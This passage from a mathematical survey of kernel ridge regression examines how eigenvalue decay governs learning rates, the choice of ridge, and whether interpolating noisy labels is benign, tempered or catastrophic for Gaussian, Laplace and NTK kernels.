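The result is similar for random inputs. Long, Peng and Wu (2024), in *A Duality Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression in the Noiseless Regime*, prove that when the data have enough symmetry, as on the sphere, the minimum-norm interpolant's worst-case squared error over targets of norm 1 is close to the lower limit, λₙ₊₁. This error falls as n^(−α), up to logarithmic factors, when the eigenvalues decay as a power law, and near-exponentially when they decay near-exponentially.

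They also measure the target's smoothness relative to the kernel, using the largest s for which Σᵢ aᵢ²/λᵢ^s is finite. The native space corresponds to s = 1. For smoother targets the power-law rate improves to n^(−αs), but only up to s = 2. (The paper's introduction has max(s, 2) in the exponent where its theorem has min(s, 2).) The Laplace column shows this limit. The target cos 3θ is infinitely smooth, but α = 2 on the circle, so the squared error can fall no faster than n^(−4). The root-mean-square error falls by a factor of about 4 whenever n doubles.

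*A Convergence Analysis of the Random Feature Method for Linear PDEs* (Chen, Luo and Peng, 2026) extends the principle to differential equations, where the data are values of the equation's terms rather than of its solution. Up to constants, the worst-case squared error again lies between the eigenvalue at index n + 1 and the eigenvalue at an index of order n/log n.

### Clean labels from a rougher function

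If the target lies outside the native space, the norm of the interpolant grows without limit as the points fill the region. Ehring and colleagues prove that for continuous targets this happens only outside the native space. They also prove that, for Sobolev kernels and evenly spread points, the interpolants converge in root mean square to any continuous target, even when the norm grows. If the target has fewer derivatives than the native space requires, but still enough for the standard theorems, the error falls at the rate the target's smoothness allows.

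No such guarantee exists for the Gaussian kernel of fixed width. On an interval with grid spacing g, every function exp(−(x − xⱼ)²/w²) is a common factor times a power of t = exp(2gx/w²), so the interpolant is that factor times a polynomial in t of degree n − 1. As g shrinks, t becomes almost linear in x, and the interpolant behaves like a polynomial fitted through evenly spaced points. Runge showed in 1901 that such interpolation can fail even with clean labels. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1, the polynomials swing more and more widely near the ends as points are added. This target has derivatives of every order but lies outside the Gaussian's native space, whose members equal their Taylor series everywhere.

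The trouble comes from the ends of the interval. A circle has no ends, and with evenly spaced points on it, the Gaussian interpolants of a triangle wave converge as fast as the Laplace ones. *Cardinal Interpolation with Gaussian Kernels* (2010) proves that a fixed-width Gaussian also works for functions with finitely many derivatives if the grid covers all of space. *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation* (2026) finds numerical signs of a similar failure in minimum-norm polynomial interpolation for some targets outside the native space. It is an open question which targets outside that space the method still recovers.

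Rounding is a second obstacle. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, calculate that for 21 evenly spaced points on the unit interval and a fairly wide Gaussian, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is more than 10²⁴ times the smallest. Software therefore adds a small ridge by default, 10⁻⁸ in one popular package and 10⁻⁶ in another, even when the labels are clean. Karvonen and Oates think it makes more sense to start with a rougher Matérn kernel, and they advise against the Gaussian as a default for both regression and interpolation.

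### Effective dimension and the best ridge

From here on, the ridge δ is relative to the average squared error, so ridge regression adds δ to the eigenvalues of Kₙ/n. With enough data, it then multiplies the target's coefficient aᵢ by approximately λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ). This has two effects on the excess error. The shrinkage loses part of the target, at a cost of

Σᵢ aᵢ² (δ/(λᵢ + δ))² ≤ δ‖g‖²/4

where g is the true function. The label noise adds an error of about σ²/n to each coefficient before shrinkage, so its total contribution is at most σ²N(δ)/n, where

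N(δ) = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ)

This sum, N(δ), is the effective dimension. An eigenvalue far above δ adds about 1 to the sum and one far below δ adds almost 0, so N(δ) is roughly the number of coefficients the method fits.

If λᵢ = i^(−α), the first δ^(−1/α) eigenvalues exceed δ, and the later terms add up to a multiple of δ^(−1/α), so the effective dimension N(δ) is of order δ^(−1/α). If λᵢ = exp(−C i^(1/m)), N(δ) is of order log^m(1/δ). Scetbon and Harchaoui prove this for kernels on the sphere and show that for the Gaussian kernel the order can be reduced by a further factor of (log log(1/δ))^m. On the circle, lowering the ridge from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ raises the effective dimension from 10 to 17 for the Gaussian kernel (w = 1), and from 56 to about 1,770 for the Laplace kernel (c = 1).

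The best ridge balances the two costs. Under power-law decay, setting δ equal to δ^(−1/α)/n gives δ = n^(−α/(α+1)), and the excess error is of the same order:

n^(−α/(α+1))

Andrea Caponnetto and Ernesto De Vito proved in 2007 that ridge regression attains this rate for targets in the native space and that no method can improve on it in the worst case. For the Laplace kernel and the NTK, the rate is n^(−0.6) on the ordinary sphere and about n^(−0.53) on the sphere in ten dimensions. When the eigenvalues decay near-exponentially, a ridge of about 1/n gives an excess error of order log^m(n)/n, up to a slightly larger power of the logarithm.

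The logarithm can offset much of the second rate's apparent advantage. With a million labels and all constants set to 1, the Gaussian rate on the ordinary sphere is 0.00019, against 0.00025 for the Laplace kernel. On the sphere in ten dimensions, log⁹(n)/n is about 18,000, so the bound is uninformative. The two rates also apply to different targets, because the Gaussian's native space is much smaller. In a numerical check on the sphere in four dimensions, Scetbon and Harchaoui gave each kernel a target from its own native space, and the measured errors matched the predicted rates once n was large.

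A fairer comparison uses the same target for both kernels. Take 1,000 evenly spaced points on the circle, label noise of variance 1, and two targets of mean square 1. One is a wave of frequency 3, and the other is a square wave that jumps between 1 and −1. Minimising the sum of the two costs over δ gives:

| Target | Kernel | Best ridge | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of frequency 3 | Laplace (c = 1) | 0.0024 | 0.023 |
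| Wave of frequency 3 | Gaussian (w = 1) | 0.0007 | 0.010 |
| Square wave | Laplace (c = 1) | 0.0016 | 0.045 |
| Square wave | Gaussian (w = 1) | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.055 |

The Gaussian kernel predicts better than the neural tangent kernel on the smooth target and slightly worse on the rough one, which is far outside the Gaussian kernel's native space. The two kernels differ most in the ridge.

### When the target is rougher or smoother than the kernel expects

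For a target of relative smoothness s, the learning rate under power-law decay is n^(−αs/(αs+1)). Caponnetto and De Vito's theory covers s from 1 to 2. *On the Optimality of Misspecified Kernel Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that for Sobolev kernels the rate is also optimal for rougher targets, with s between 0 and 1. If the target has r derivatives, then s = r/τ and α = 2τ/m, so αs = 2r/m and the rate becomes

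n^(−2r/(2r+m))

With a tuned ridge, all Sobolev kernels learn a given target at the same rate, whatever their smoothness τ, as long as s is at most 2.

The rate stops improving once s exceeds 2, which is called saturation. Ridge regression shrinks even the leading coefficients by a fraction of about δ/λᵢ, so the squared error from shrinkage is at least of order δ², however smooth the target is. Balancing δ² against δ^(−1/α)/n gives a rate of n^(−2α/(2α+1)). For the Laplace kernel and the NTK, saturation begins when the target has r = m + 1 derivatives, and on the ordinary sphere the rate can't improve beyond n^(−0.75).

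A kernel smoother than the target can make the ridge easier to choose. *Kernel Ridge Regression over Hölder Classes* (2026) considers Sobolev kernels with τ = r + m/2 and proves that a ridge δ proportional to 1/n gives the optimal rate for the target and the correspondingly slower optimal rate for its derivatives. This ridge works because the eigenvalue at frequency k is about k^(−2r−m), which falls to 1/n at k = n^(1/(2r+m)), the frequency where the optimal method stops fitting. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) notes that this ridge is the natural one in Gaussian process regression, a probabilistic version of the same method in which nδ is the assumed noise variance.

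One remedy for the Gaussian kernel is to shrink its width w as n grows. The eigenvalues start to fall steeply at a frequency of about 1/w, so a width of n^(−1/(2r+m)) puts the cut-off at the right frequency. Mona Eberts and Ingo Steinwart proved that ridge regression with a shrinking width attains essentially the optimal rate.

The other remedy is to keep the width fixed and make the ridge extremely small. Steve Smale and Ding-Xuan Zhou showed that functions of Gaussian norm at most R can approximate a target with r derivatives to within a squared error of order (log R)^(−r/2). This is slow in R, but a small ridge is cheap because the effective dimension grows only with log(1/δ). Dommel and Lakshmanan set δ = exp(−n^(2/(2m+r))) and obtain a squared error of order

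n^(−r/(2m+r))

For two derivatives in one dimension, this rate is n^(−0.5), while the optimal rate is n^(−0.8). They conjecture that the approximation error is really (log R)^(−2r). If so, the same argument would give the optimal rate. They call their result the first polynomial rate for a fixed width, but Lin and Reimherr (2024), in *Smoothness Adaptive Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, had already proved that a fixed-width Gaussian can be optimal for such targets and given a procedure that adapts to unknown smoothness. The Gaussian kernel has an advantage over the Laplace kernel here because the Gaussian doesn't saturate at any finite number of derivatives.

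### A floor on the ridge

These theorems assume that one can use any ridge. Dommel and Pichler argue that the Gaussian kernel justifies ridges far below the usual 1/n, often close to machine precision. The best ridge can be even smaller. With a million noisy labels from the square wave, it is around 10^(−1000) for the Gaussian kernel, far below the smallest positive number that standard computer arithmetic can represent. That ridge would give an excess error of about 0.0018, but if the ridge can't go below 10⁻⁶, the error stays at about 0.045. The Laplace kernel reaches 0.0014 with a ridge of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so this limit doesn't affect it.

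Bietti and Bach saw a similar effect in an experiment with random inputs on the sphere in four dimensions and a target equal to 1 on a cap and 0 elsewhere. When they tuned the ridge over a wide enough range, all the kernels improved at a similar rate as n grew. When they raised the smallest ridge allowed, the NTK and the Laplace kernel did better than the others at large n. This minimum represented a limited optimisation budget, since gradient descent takes longer to reach a solution with a smaller ridge. Slow eigenvalue decay thus helped with computation more than with the statistical rate.

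### From clean labels to noisy ones

Clean labels allow a squared error of n^(−αs), while noisy ones allow only n^(−αs/(αs+1)). Several papers had reported the faster rate without explaining why it differed from the classical one. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, show that both can appear in a single learning curve. Suppose the noise is weak and s is at most 2. At first the error from seeing too few points is larger than the error from noise, and the curve follows the clean rate. Without a ridge, noise adds an amount of order σ², which becomes the larger part when n passes

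σ^(−2/(αs))

Beyond this value of n, a ridge is needed to reduce the error further. With the best ridge, the curve settles into the slower noisy rate once n is well above both this value and 1/σ². For σ = 0.01, α = 1.5 and s = 1, the clean rate holds up to several hundred labels and the noisy rate begins at around 10,000. With very weak noise, the noisy rate may therefore never appear in practice.

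Cui and colleagues derive this under the Gaussian-feature assumption, which replaces the eigenfunctions at random inputs with independent Gaussian variables, and one of their limits isn't fully rigorous. They tested the predictions on real inputs with noise added to the labels, estimating α and s from each kernel matrix and its labels instead of fitting them to the learning curves. For MNIST digits labelled as odd or even, with a polynomial kernel, they estimated α = 1.2 and s = 0.3, so the predicted rates were n^(−0.36) for clean labels and n^(−0.26) for noisy ones. The measured curves agreed well with these rates. Without a ridge, the curves for Fashion-MNIST fell and then levelled off, as predicted. The evidence with a tuned ridge is weaker, because the two exponents are close together. On a dataset of superconducting materials, Cui and colleagues couldn't tell which rate the curve followed,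 and on Fashion-MNIST they saw only the clean-label rate.

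## How does eigenvalue decay set the damage done by fitting noise?

A minimum-norm interpolant reproduces every error in its training labels. The harm to its predictions at new inputs depends mainly on how steeply the eigenvalues fall near index n, where n is the number of labels. Power-law decay multiplies the noise variance by a fixed factor, whereas near-exponential decay multiplies it by a factor that grows without limit as n increases. Both results come from a formula for average test error that rests on one strong assumption.

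### A formula for the test error

Peter Sollich derived an early version of the formula in 2001 for Gaussian process regression. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan connected it to wide neural networks in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020), and their derivation also covers regression without a ridge. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues reached equivalent equations through random matrix theory in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator* (2020). Simon, Dickens and colleagues gave a simpler derivation that begins with an exact result in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021).

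Let uᵢ be the list of values that the eigenfunction φᵢ takes at the n training inputs. By Mercer's formula, the kernel matrix Kₙ is the sum of λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ over all i. Now suppose that the true function is φᵢ itself and that the labels are clean, so that they equal uᵢ. The minimum-norm interpolant then contains φᵢ with the coefficient

Lᵢ = λᵢuᵢᵀKₙ⁻¹uᵢ

Simon and colleagues call Lᵢ the learnability of φᵢ. It is 1 if the interpolant contains all of φᵢ and 0 if it contains none. Adding up the learnabilities gives the trace of Kₙ⁻¹Kₙ, which is the n × n identity matrix, so

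Σᵢ Lᵢ = n

The total is the same for every kernel, so kernels differ only in how they distribute it. Raising one eigenvalue can only improve learning of its own eigenfunction and worsen learning of the others.

To find the distribution, write Kₙ as A + λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, where A contains all the other terms. A standard formula for the inverse of such a sum gives

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κᵢ), with κᵢ = 1/(uᵢᵀA⁻¹uᵢ)

So far everything is exact, but κᵢ depends on i and on the random inputs. Here the theory needs the same Gaussian-feature assumption as Cui and colleagues' learning curves, with independent standard normal draws in place of the values φᵢ(xⱼ). Simon and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that for large n all the κᵢ are then close to a single number κ. Since the learnabilities add up to n, κ must solve

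Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n

Jacot and colleagues call κ the signal capture threshold. The method learns eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are far above κ and misses those whose eigenvalues are far below it. Adding a ridge δ directly to the diagonal of Kₙ adds a term δ/κ to the left-hand side, which raises the threshold.

For a true function g = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ and label noise of variance σ², the predicted test error is

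E = E₀ (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²aᵢ² + σ²), with E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

The factor E₀ is the overfitting coefficient, and it arises because the predictor varies from one training set to another. The average predictor over many training sets has coefficients Lᵢaᵢ, and its test error is the expression in brackets. When the predictor is trained on a single set, its i-th coefficient varies around this average with variance E Lᵢ²/n. This variance depends on the whole test error E because the part of the labels that the method fails to capture disturbs the fit in the same way as noise. The total error is therefore the bracket plus E Σᵢ Lᵢ²/n, and solving for E gives the formula.

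### What the assumption discards

The true values of the eigenfunctions at a random input are uncorrelated but not independent. On the circle, for example, the value of cos θ determines cos 2θ. Neither can exceed 1, whereas a normal variable has no upper limit. The assumption discards this structure and keeps only the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients.

The main reason to accept the theory is that its predictions usually match experiments. Jacot and colleagues used it to estimate test error from the training data alone. Their estimates closely followed the measured errors for Gaussian, Laplace and similar kernels with many widths and ridges, on 2,000 MNIST images of the digits 7 and 9 and on 1,000 examples from the Higgs dataset. Simon and colleagues also found good agreement for the NTK of a deep ReLU network on the circle, the sphere, the corners of a high-dimensional cube and two-class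 image data.

These tests don't settle what happens without a ridge. Jacot and colleagues prove error bounds under the Gaussian-feature assumption, but these bounds grow without limit as the ridge goes to zero. Some real kernels in low dimension also depart from the predictions.

### The overfitting coefficient is a slope

Without a ridge, E₀ has a simple interpretation. Differentiating Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) with respect to ln κ gives −Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ). Since the learnabilities add up to n, summing over i gives

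dn/d ln κ = −Σᵢ Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ) = −(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) = −n/E₀

and therefore

E₀ = d ln(1/κ) / d ln n

If 1% more data lowers the threshold κ by 2%, the overfitting coefficient E₀ is 2. For the spectra considered here, κ falls at about the same rate as λₙ, so E₀ is roughly the steepness of the spectrum near index n on a log-log plot.

If λᵢ = i^(−α), then κ is proportional to n^(−α) for large n, and

E₀ = α

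If λᵢ = exp(−C i^(1/m)), about (ln(1/κ)/C)^m eigenvalues exceed κ. Setting this number equal to n gives ln(1/κ) ≈ C n^(1/m), and so

E₀ ≈ (C/m) n^(1/m)

The table compares the two for several intrinsic dimensions m. The power law has α = 1 + 1/m, as for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK. The choice C = m is arbitrary and only for illustration. The values are large-n calculations from the formula, not measurements.

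| m | E₀, power law | E₀, near-exponential, n = 10⁶ | E₀, near-exponential, n = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 4 | 8 |

When eigenvalues decay near-exponentially in ten dimensions, doubling the coefficient E₀ takes about 1,000 times as many labels. Near-exponential decay therefore does far less damage in high dimensions at realistic sample sizes, even though E₀ still grows without limit.

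On the circle, we can solve for κ numerically using the exact eigenvalues. For the Gaussian kernel with w = 1, the formula gives an E₀ of about 10 with 11 labels, 25 with 21 and 65 with 41. For the Laplace kernel with c = 1, E₀ is already close to its limit of 2 with 11 labels.

The learnabilities explain the difference. When eigenvalues fall steeply, Lᵢ drops from almost 1 to almost 0 within a few indices of n. The sum of the Lᵢ² is then almost n, which makes the denominator of E₀ tiny. In effect, the method solves n equations for n unknown coefficients, with none to spare for absorbing the noise. When eigenvalues decay slowly, the learnabilities, which still sum to n, are spread over many eigenfunctions, and each absorbs only a little noise.

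With clean labels and a smooth target, a large E₀ does little harm, because it multiplies only the part of the target that the method fails to learn.

### Which spectra are benign, tempered or catastrophic?

Mallinar and colleagues take the formula as their starting point and let n go to infinity. The threshold κ goes to zero, so every learnability tends to 1 and the target's contribution to the bracket disappears. This requires only that the target has finite mean square and no component on functions with eigenvalue zero, so it need not belong to the native space. The test error therefore tends to σ² times the limit of E₀, and their theorem gives this limit in three cases:

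- Overfitting is benign, with error σ², if λᵢ = i^(−1) log^(−a) i for some a above 1. The fit is also benign for any spectrum if the ridge δ is fixed and positive, although the solution then no longer interpolates.
- Overfitting is tempered, with error ασ², if there is no ridge and λᵢ = i^(−α).
- Overfitting is catastrophic if there is no ridge and each eigenvalue exceeds the next by at least the same ratio as in the sequence i^(−log i), which falls faster than any power law.

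Jacot and colleagues had already shown that the noise factor stays bounded for power-law spectra but did not find its value. Mallinar and colleagues obtain the value, α, by evaluating two integrals in which complicated factors cancel. They suspect that there is a simpler way, and the slope identity provides one.

In the benign case, the steepness of the spectrum is 1 + a/ln i, which approaches 1 slowly. The coefficient on the noise variance is about 1 + (a − 1)/ln n, which is still about 1.07 with a = 2 and a million labels. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler identified this spectrum in 2020 in work on linear regression. Mallinar and colleagues know of no familiar kernel that has it in fixed dimension, and they leave finding one in closed form as an open problem.

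The theorem's fixed ridge adds a constant δ to the diagonal of Kₙ, which is a penalty weight of δ/n when the loss is the average squared error. Because δ/κ can't exceed n, κ is at least δ/n. Under a power law, only about (n/δ)^(1/α) eigenvalues lie above δ/n. As a fraction of n, this number vanishes as n grows, so Σᵢ Lᵢ²/n goes to zero and E₀ goes to 1. For the Laplace kernel and the NTK, the fraction is of order n^(−1/(m+1)). On the sphere in ten-dimensional space (m = 9), with δ = 1 and a million labels, n^(−1/(m+1)) is about 0.25, so the test error can be slow to approach σ².

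Without a ridge, the exponent α = 1 + 1/m of these two kernels gives a limiting test error of (1 + 1/m)σ². The excess error is therefore

σ²/m

The predicted excess error is half the noise variance on the ordinary sphere and a ninth of it on the sphere in ten dimensions. The predicted constant can be wrong. On a line, the Laplace interpolant approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, and their excess error is 2σ²/3 instead of the predicted σ².

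In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) prove similar results under a weaker assumption. The features must still be independent, but they can be sub-Gaussian, meaning large values are about as rare as for a normal variable, or rarer. Any bounded feature qualifies. With high probability, the excess error under a power law stays between two positive constants. Under exponential decay, it is at least proportional to n, which agrees with the formula for m = 1. The proof applies when the number of features is finite and at least a constant multiple of n.

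### The tail of small eigenvalues as a built-in ridge

To see why slow decay limits the damage, choose a cut-off k and split the kernel matrix into the terms from the first k eigenvalues and the terms from the rest, which form the tail. Each diagonal entry of the tail matrix is about

t = Σ λᵢ, with i > k

An off-diagonal entry of the tail matrix is a sum over i > k of the products λᵢφᵢ(xⱼ)φᵢ(xₗ), which are positive about as often as negative and so largely cancel. Its typical size is only √(Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ²). If the tail has many eigenvalues of similar size, this is much less than t, and the tail matrix is nearly t times the identity. The full kernel matrix is then almost the same as the kernel matrix of the first k eigenfunctions with a ridge of t added to the diagonal.

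The interpolant therefore behaves like a ridge regression solution at most inputs, with a narrow spike at each training point to meet the label. *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025) calls this the simple-spiky decomposition. Mallinar and colleagues describe an extreme version that adds a constant t to K(x, z) only when x and z are the same point. This adds t to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and leaves the kernel unchanged between different inputs, so the new kernel's interpolant equals the old kernel's ridge solution everywhere except at the training points, where it jumps to the labels.

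How well the tail imitates a ridge depends on how many eigenvalues effectively share it. Two measures of this, both called effective ranks, come from the 2020 work on linear regression:

r_k = Σλᵢ / λₖ₊₁

R_k = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

All sums run over i > k. If the tail consists of N equal eigenvalues, both ranks equal N. In general, r_k is at most R_k, and R_k is at most r_k². The off-diagonal entries together change the eigenvalues of the tail matrix by about 2√n √(Σλᵢ²), which is small compared with t if R_k is much larger than n.

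Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, turn this into a bound on the overfitting coefficient. For any k below n with R_k above n, the formula implies

E₀ ≤ 1 / ((1 − k/n)² (1 − n/R_k))

Suppose ten eigenvalues equal 1 and another 100,000 equal 1/100,000. With 1,000 labels and k = 10, the bound is 1.03, so fitting the noise does almost no damage. The small eigenvalues add up to 1 and act as a ridge of that size.

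The spectra of common kernels are less favourable. Under a power law, the tail sum beyond k is about k^(1−α)/(α − 1), so r_k is about k/(α − 1). For the Laplace kernel and the NTK this equals mk, so the built-in ridge gets stronger as the dimension m rises. Under exponential decay there is almost no ridge. If λᵢ = e^(−i), r_k is 1.58 at every k, because the next eigenvalue makes up most of the tail.

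Cheng and colleagues find the same contrast in the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. It is of order nλₙ under power-law decay, but only about λₙ under exponential decay with Gaussian features. In both cases it has the same order as the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues beyond index n.

### A ratio test

Mallinar and colleagues conjectured that power laws mark the boundary between benign and catastrophic overfitting, but their theorem leaves gaps. In particular, its catastrophic case compares each eigenvalue with the next, so it doesn't strictly cover the Gaussian kernel on the sphere, where many eigenvalues are equal. Zhou and colleagues close these gaps with a test based on the ratio k/r_k. If the spectrum is fixed and has infinitely many positive eigenvalues, overfitting is

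- benign if k/r_k tends to 0,
- tempered if it tends to a positive finite number,
- catastrophic if it tends to infinity.

| Eigenvalues | r_k for large k | k/r_k | E₀ for large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| i^(−1) log^(−a) i | k ln k/(a − 1) | (a − 1)/ln k | 1 + (a − 1)/ln n |
| i^(−α) | k/(α − 1) | α − 1 | α |
| Laplace kernel, ReLU NTK | mk | 1/m | 1 + 1/m |
| exp(−C i^(1/m)), m > 1 | (m/C) k^(1−1/m) | (C/m) k^(1/m) | (C/m) n^(1/m) |

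In every row, E₀ is approximately 1 + k/r_k at k = n. On the sphere, the Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues form one block of equal values for each degree, and the blocks get longer as the degree rises. At the start of the block for degree j, k/r_k is roughly j/m, which goes to infinity, so the kernel counts as catastrophic under the test.

Zhou and colleagues also give E₀ a meaning at finite sample sizes. They define the cost of overfitting as the interpolant's test error divided by the test error with the best possible ridge, for the same kernel and the same number of labels. A ridge raises κ and lowers every learnability, so it can only increase the bracket in the test-error formula. Whatever the ridge, the overfitting coefficient is also at least 1. The test error with any ridge is therefore at least the bracket without one, and the interpolant's error is exactly E₀ times that bracket. It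 follows that

cost of overfitting ≤ E₀

This holds for every target, including those the kernel can't learn well. The two sides are equal if the labels are pure noise, so no better bound is possible without information about the target. The same argument covers any ridge smaller than the best one. According to the formula, leaving out the ridge thus raises the test error by at most about 11% for the NTK on the sphere in ten dimensions with many labels.

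### Experiments with the three spectra

Mallinar and colleagues tested the calculation on features that satisfy the Gaussian assumption by construction. They drew 10,000 independent normal features, set the i-th eigenvalue to exactly i^(−α), and added noise of variance 1 to the labels. The interpolant's test error approached α as the number of labels grew, and with 1,024 labels it was close to α for every exponent they tried. This confirms the algebra but can't show whether real eigenfunctions behave like independent normal variables.

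Another experiment used actual kernels, with inputs spread uniformly over spheres of several dimensions. The true function was zero and the labels were pure noise of variance 1, so any nonzero prediction was an error. The errors reported are medians over 100 runs. With a ridge of 0.1, the Gaussian kernel's error fell towards zero as n grew. Without a ridge, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off and the Gaussian kernel's error eventually rose. In higher dimensions the Gaussian kernel's error was lower at the same n and began to rise later, as expected from the factor n^(1/m).

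Separate runs with the Laplace kernel tested the predicted excess error of σ²/m. The measured excess fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. Mallinar and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was approaching 1/m or a smaller multiple of it, so the experiment supports the dependence on dimension more strongly than the predicted constant.

With high-dimensional inputs, the Gaussian kernel may not overfit catastrophically at practical sample sizes. Mallinar and colleagues saw no sign of catastrophic overfitting with up to a million samples on a sphere of dimension about 1,000, where n^(1/m) is only about 1.014 even at a million samples. They also corrupted some of the MNIST training labels and fitted Gaussian and Laplace kernels to all ten classes until each kernel classified every training image as labelled. Label noise harmed the Gaussian kernel more, but its error did not look catastrophic. They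 attribute this to the high input dimension, for which 60,000 images are too few to show the limiting behaviour.

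## Does interpolating noisy labels fail for real kernels in fixed dimension?

The formula for the overfitting coefficient replaces a kernel's eigenfunctions with independent normal variables. Theorems that don't make this assumption confirm that, for common kernels in fixed dimension, interpolating noisy labels keeps the test error above the lowest possible value, but they establish much less about how large the error becomes. Adding narrow spikes to the kernel can avoid this problem.

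### Joining the dots

On a line, we can solve the Laplace kernel exactly. Its interpolant is a weighted sum of the functions exp(−c|x − xⱼ|), and between two neighbouring training points each of these is a multiple of e^(cx) or e^(−cx). The labels at the two ends of a gap therefore determine the interpolant inside it. If the gap has length h and the labels are y₁ and y₂, the value at a distance u from the first point is

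f = (y₁ sinh(c(h − u)) + y₂ sinh(cu)) / sinh(ch)

where sinh v = (e^v − e^(−v))/2. For small v, sinh v is close to v, so when ch is small this is almost the straight line between the two labels. With c fixed, the gaps shrink as data accumulate, and the interpolant joins the dots.

The noise in a straight line between two labels has an average variance of 2σ²/3, whatever the length of the gap. The excess error therefore tends to 2σ²/3 for both random and evenly spaced inputs. The eigenvalues decay as i^(−2) here, so the formula correctly predicts tempered overfitting, but it gives an excess error of σ², which is 1.5 times the true limit.

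A narrower kernel might do better, so suppose that c grows with n and keeps ch at a fixed value. For evenly spaced points, a true function equal to 1 everywhere and noise of variance 1, the exact solution gives:

| c × gap | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

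As the kernel narrows, the interpolant falls towards zero between the training points, which removes both the noise and the true function. Even at the best kernel width, the excess error is about 0.5.

### Lower bounds for random inputs

The same trade-off makes every width fail in higher dimensions. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, prove this for the Laplace kernel when the dimension d is odd. They assume that the inputs have a density on the unit ball that lies between two positive constants, that the true function g is smooth and not identically zero, and that the noise is 1 or −1 with equal probability. With probability approaching 1, the excess error stays above a positive constant for all values of c at once, so choosing c after seeing the data doesn't help.

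In odd dimensions, the native-space norm has an explicit form that combines the squares of the function and its derivatives up to order (d + 1)/2. The squared derivatives of order j have weight proportional to c^(−2j). The proof compares the kernel's width with the distance between most training points and their nearest neighbours, which is of order n^(−1/d).

If c is at most of order n^(1/d), the norm keeps the interpolant fairly smooth on the scale of the gaps between training points. The interpolant differs from g by exactly 1 at every training point, and this difference can't vanish within a distance much shorter than n^(−1/d). It therefore remains substantial in a ball of volume order 1/n around each training point, and together the n balls cover a constant fraction of the domain.

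If c is larger, the derivatives hardly count and the norm is almost the root-mean-square size of the function. Narrow spikes are then cheap. The interpolant has a mean square of at most two-thirds of that of g, so it can't be close to g. The two ranges of c overlap, which leaves no width uncovered. (The paper associates straight-line interpolation with large c, but it occurs when c is small compared with 1/h.)

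In 2022, Simon Buchholz extended the result to all dimensions d and to Sobolev kernels whose native space has τ derivatives, with τ between d/2 and 3d/4. The Laplace kernel has τ = (d + 1)/2, which is in this range only when d is at least 3. The upper limit relates to close pairs of inputs. To bound the norm of the interpolant, one can put a bump at each training point, narrow enough to avoid the neighbours. A bump of height 1 and radius r has a squared norm of order r^(d−2τ), which grows as r shrinks. For random inputs, this quantity has finite variance only if τ is below 3d/4.

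The harm can occur without exact interpolation. Under Buchholz's assumptions, *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) shows that a function has an excess error of at least a constant times σ² if its training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolant. This covers gradient descent that runs too long and ridge regression with too small a ridge. A function with such a low training error has to fit part of the noise, and with high probability this part is spread over a non-vanishing fraction of the points.

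For data on a whole sphere, Haas and colleagues remove the upper limit on smoothness. This brings in the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK with biases in every dimension, although the bound applies only to the error averaged over training sets. They start from a lower bound on the noise error,

(σ²/n) Σᵢ λᵢ(K*)/λᵢ(K)²

Here λᵢ(K) is the i-th eigenvalue of Kₙ/n, and λᵢ(K*) is the corresponding eigenvalue for a second kernel K*, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the first kernel's. As n grows, each ratio should approach 1, but the number of ratios also grows, and existing concentration bounds can't control all of them. Haas and colleagues control enough of them to show that the average stays above a positive constant.

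The theorem also allows a ridge up to a constant times n^(−α), where α is the exponent of the eigenvalue decay, so the ridge can be about as large as the n-th eigenvalue, λₙ. For comparable kernels on regions of d-dimensional space, suitably chosen larger ridges do bring the excess error to zero. The ridge therefore starts to help roughly when it exceeds λₙ.

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, show that the problem isn't specific to kernels. Their norms use the p-th powers of derivatives up to order k, for any p of at least 1, and only p = 2 corresponds to a kernel. They consider all interpolants whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible, with k between d/p and 1.5d/p. The excess error is then at least a constant times

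γ^(−pd/(kp−d))

For the norm of the Laplace kernel in three dimensions, this is γ^(−6), so doubling the permitted norm weakens the bound by a factor of 64. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a small error for a much spikier interpolant.

Power-law decay alone gives almost the same conclusion. Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, assume eigenvalues proportional to i^(−α) and a regularity condition on the eigenfunctions that holds for uniform data on the sphere. For any ε > 0 and large enough n, the expected excess error given the inputs is, with high probability, at least a constant times

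σ² n^(−ε)

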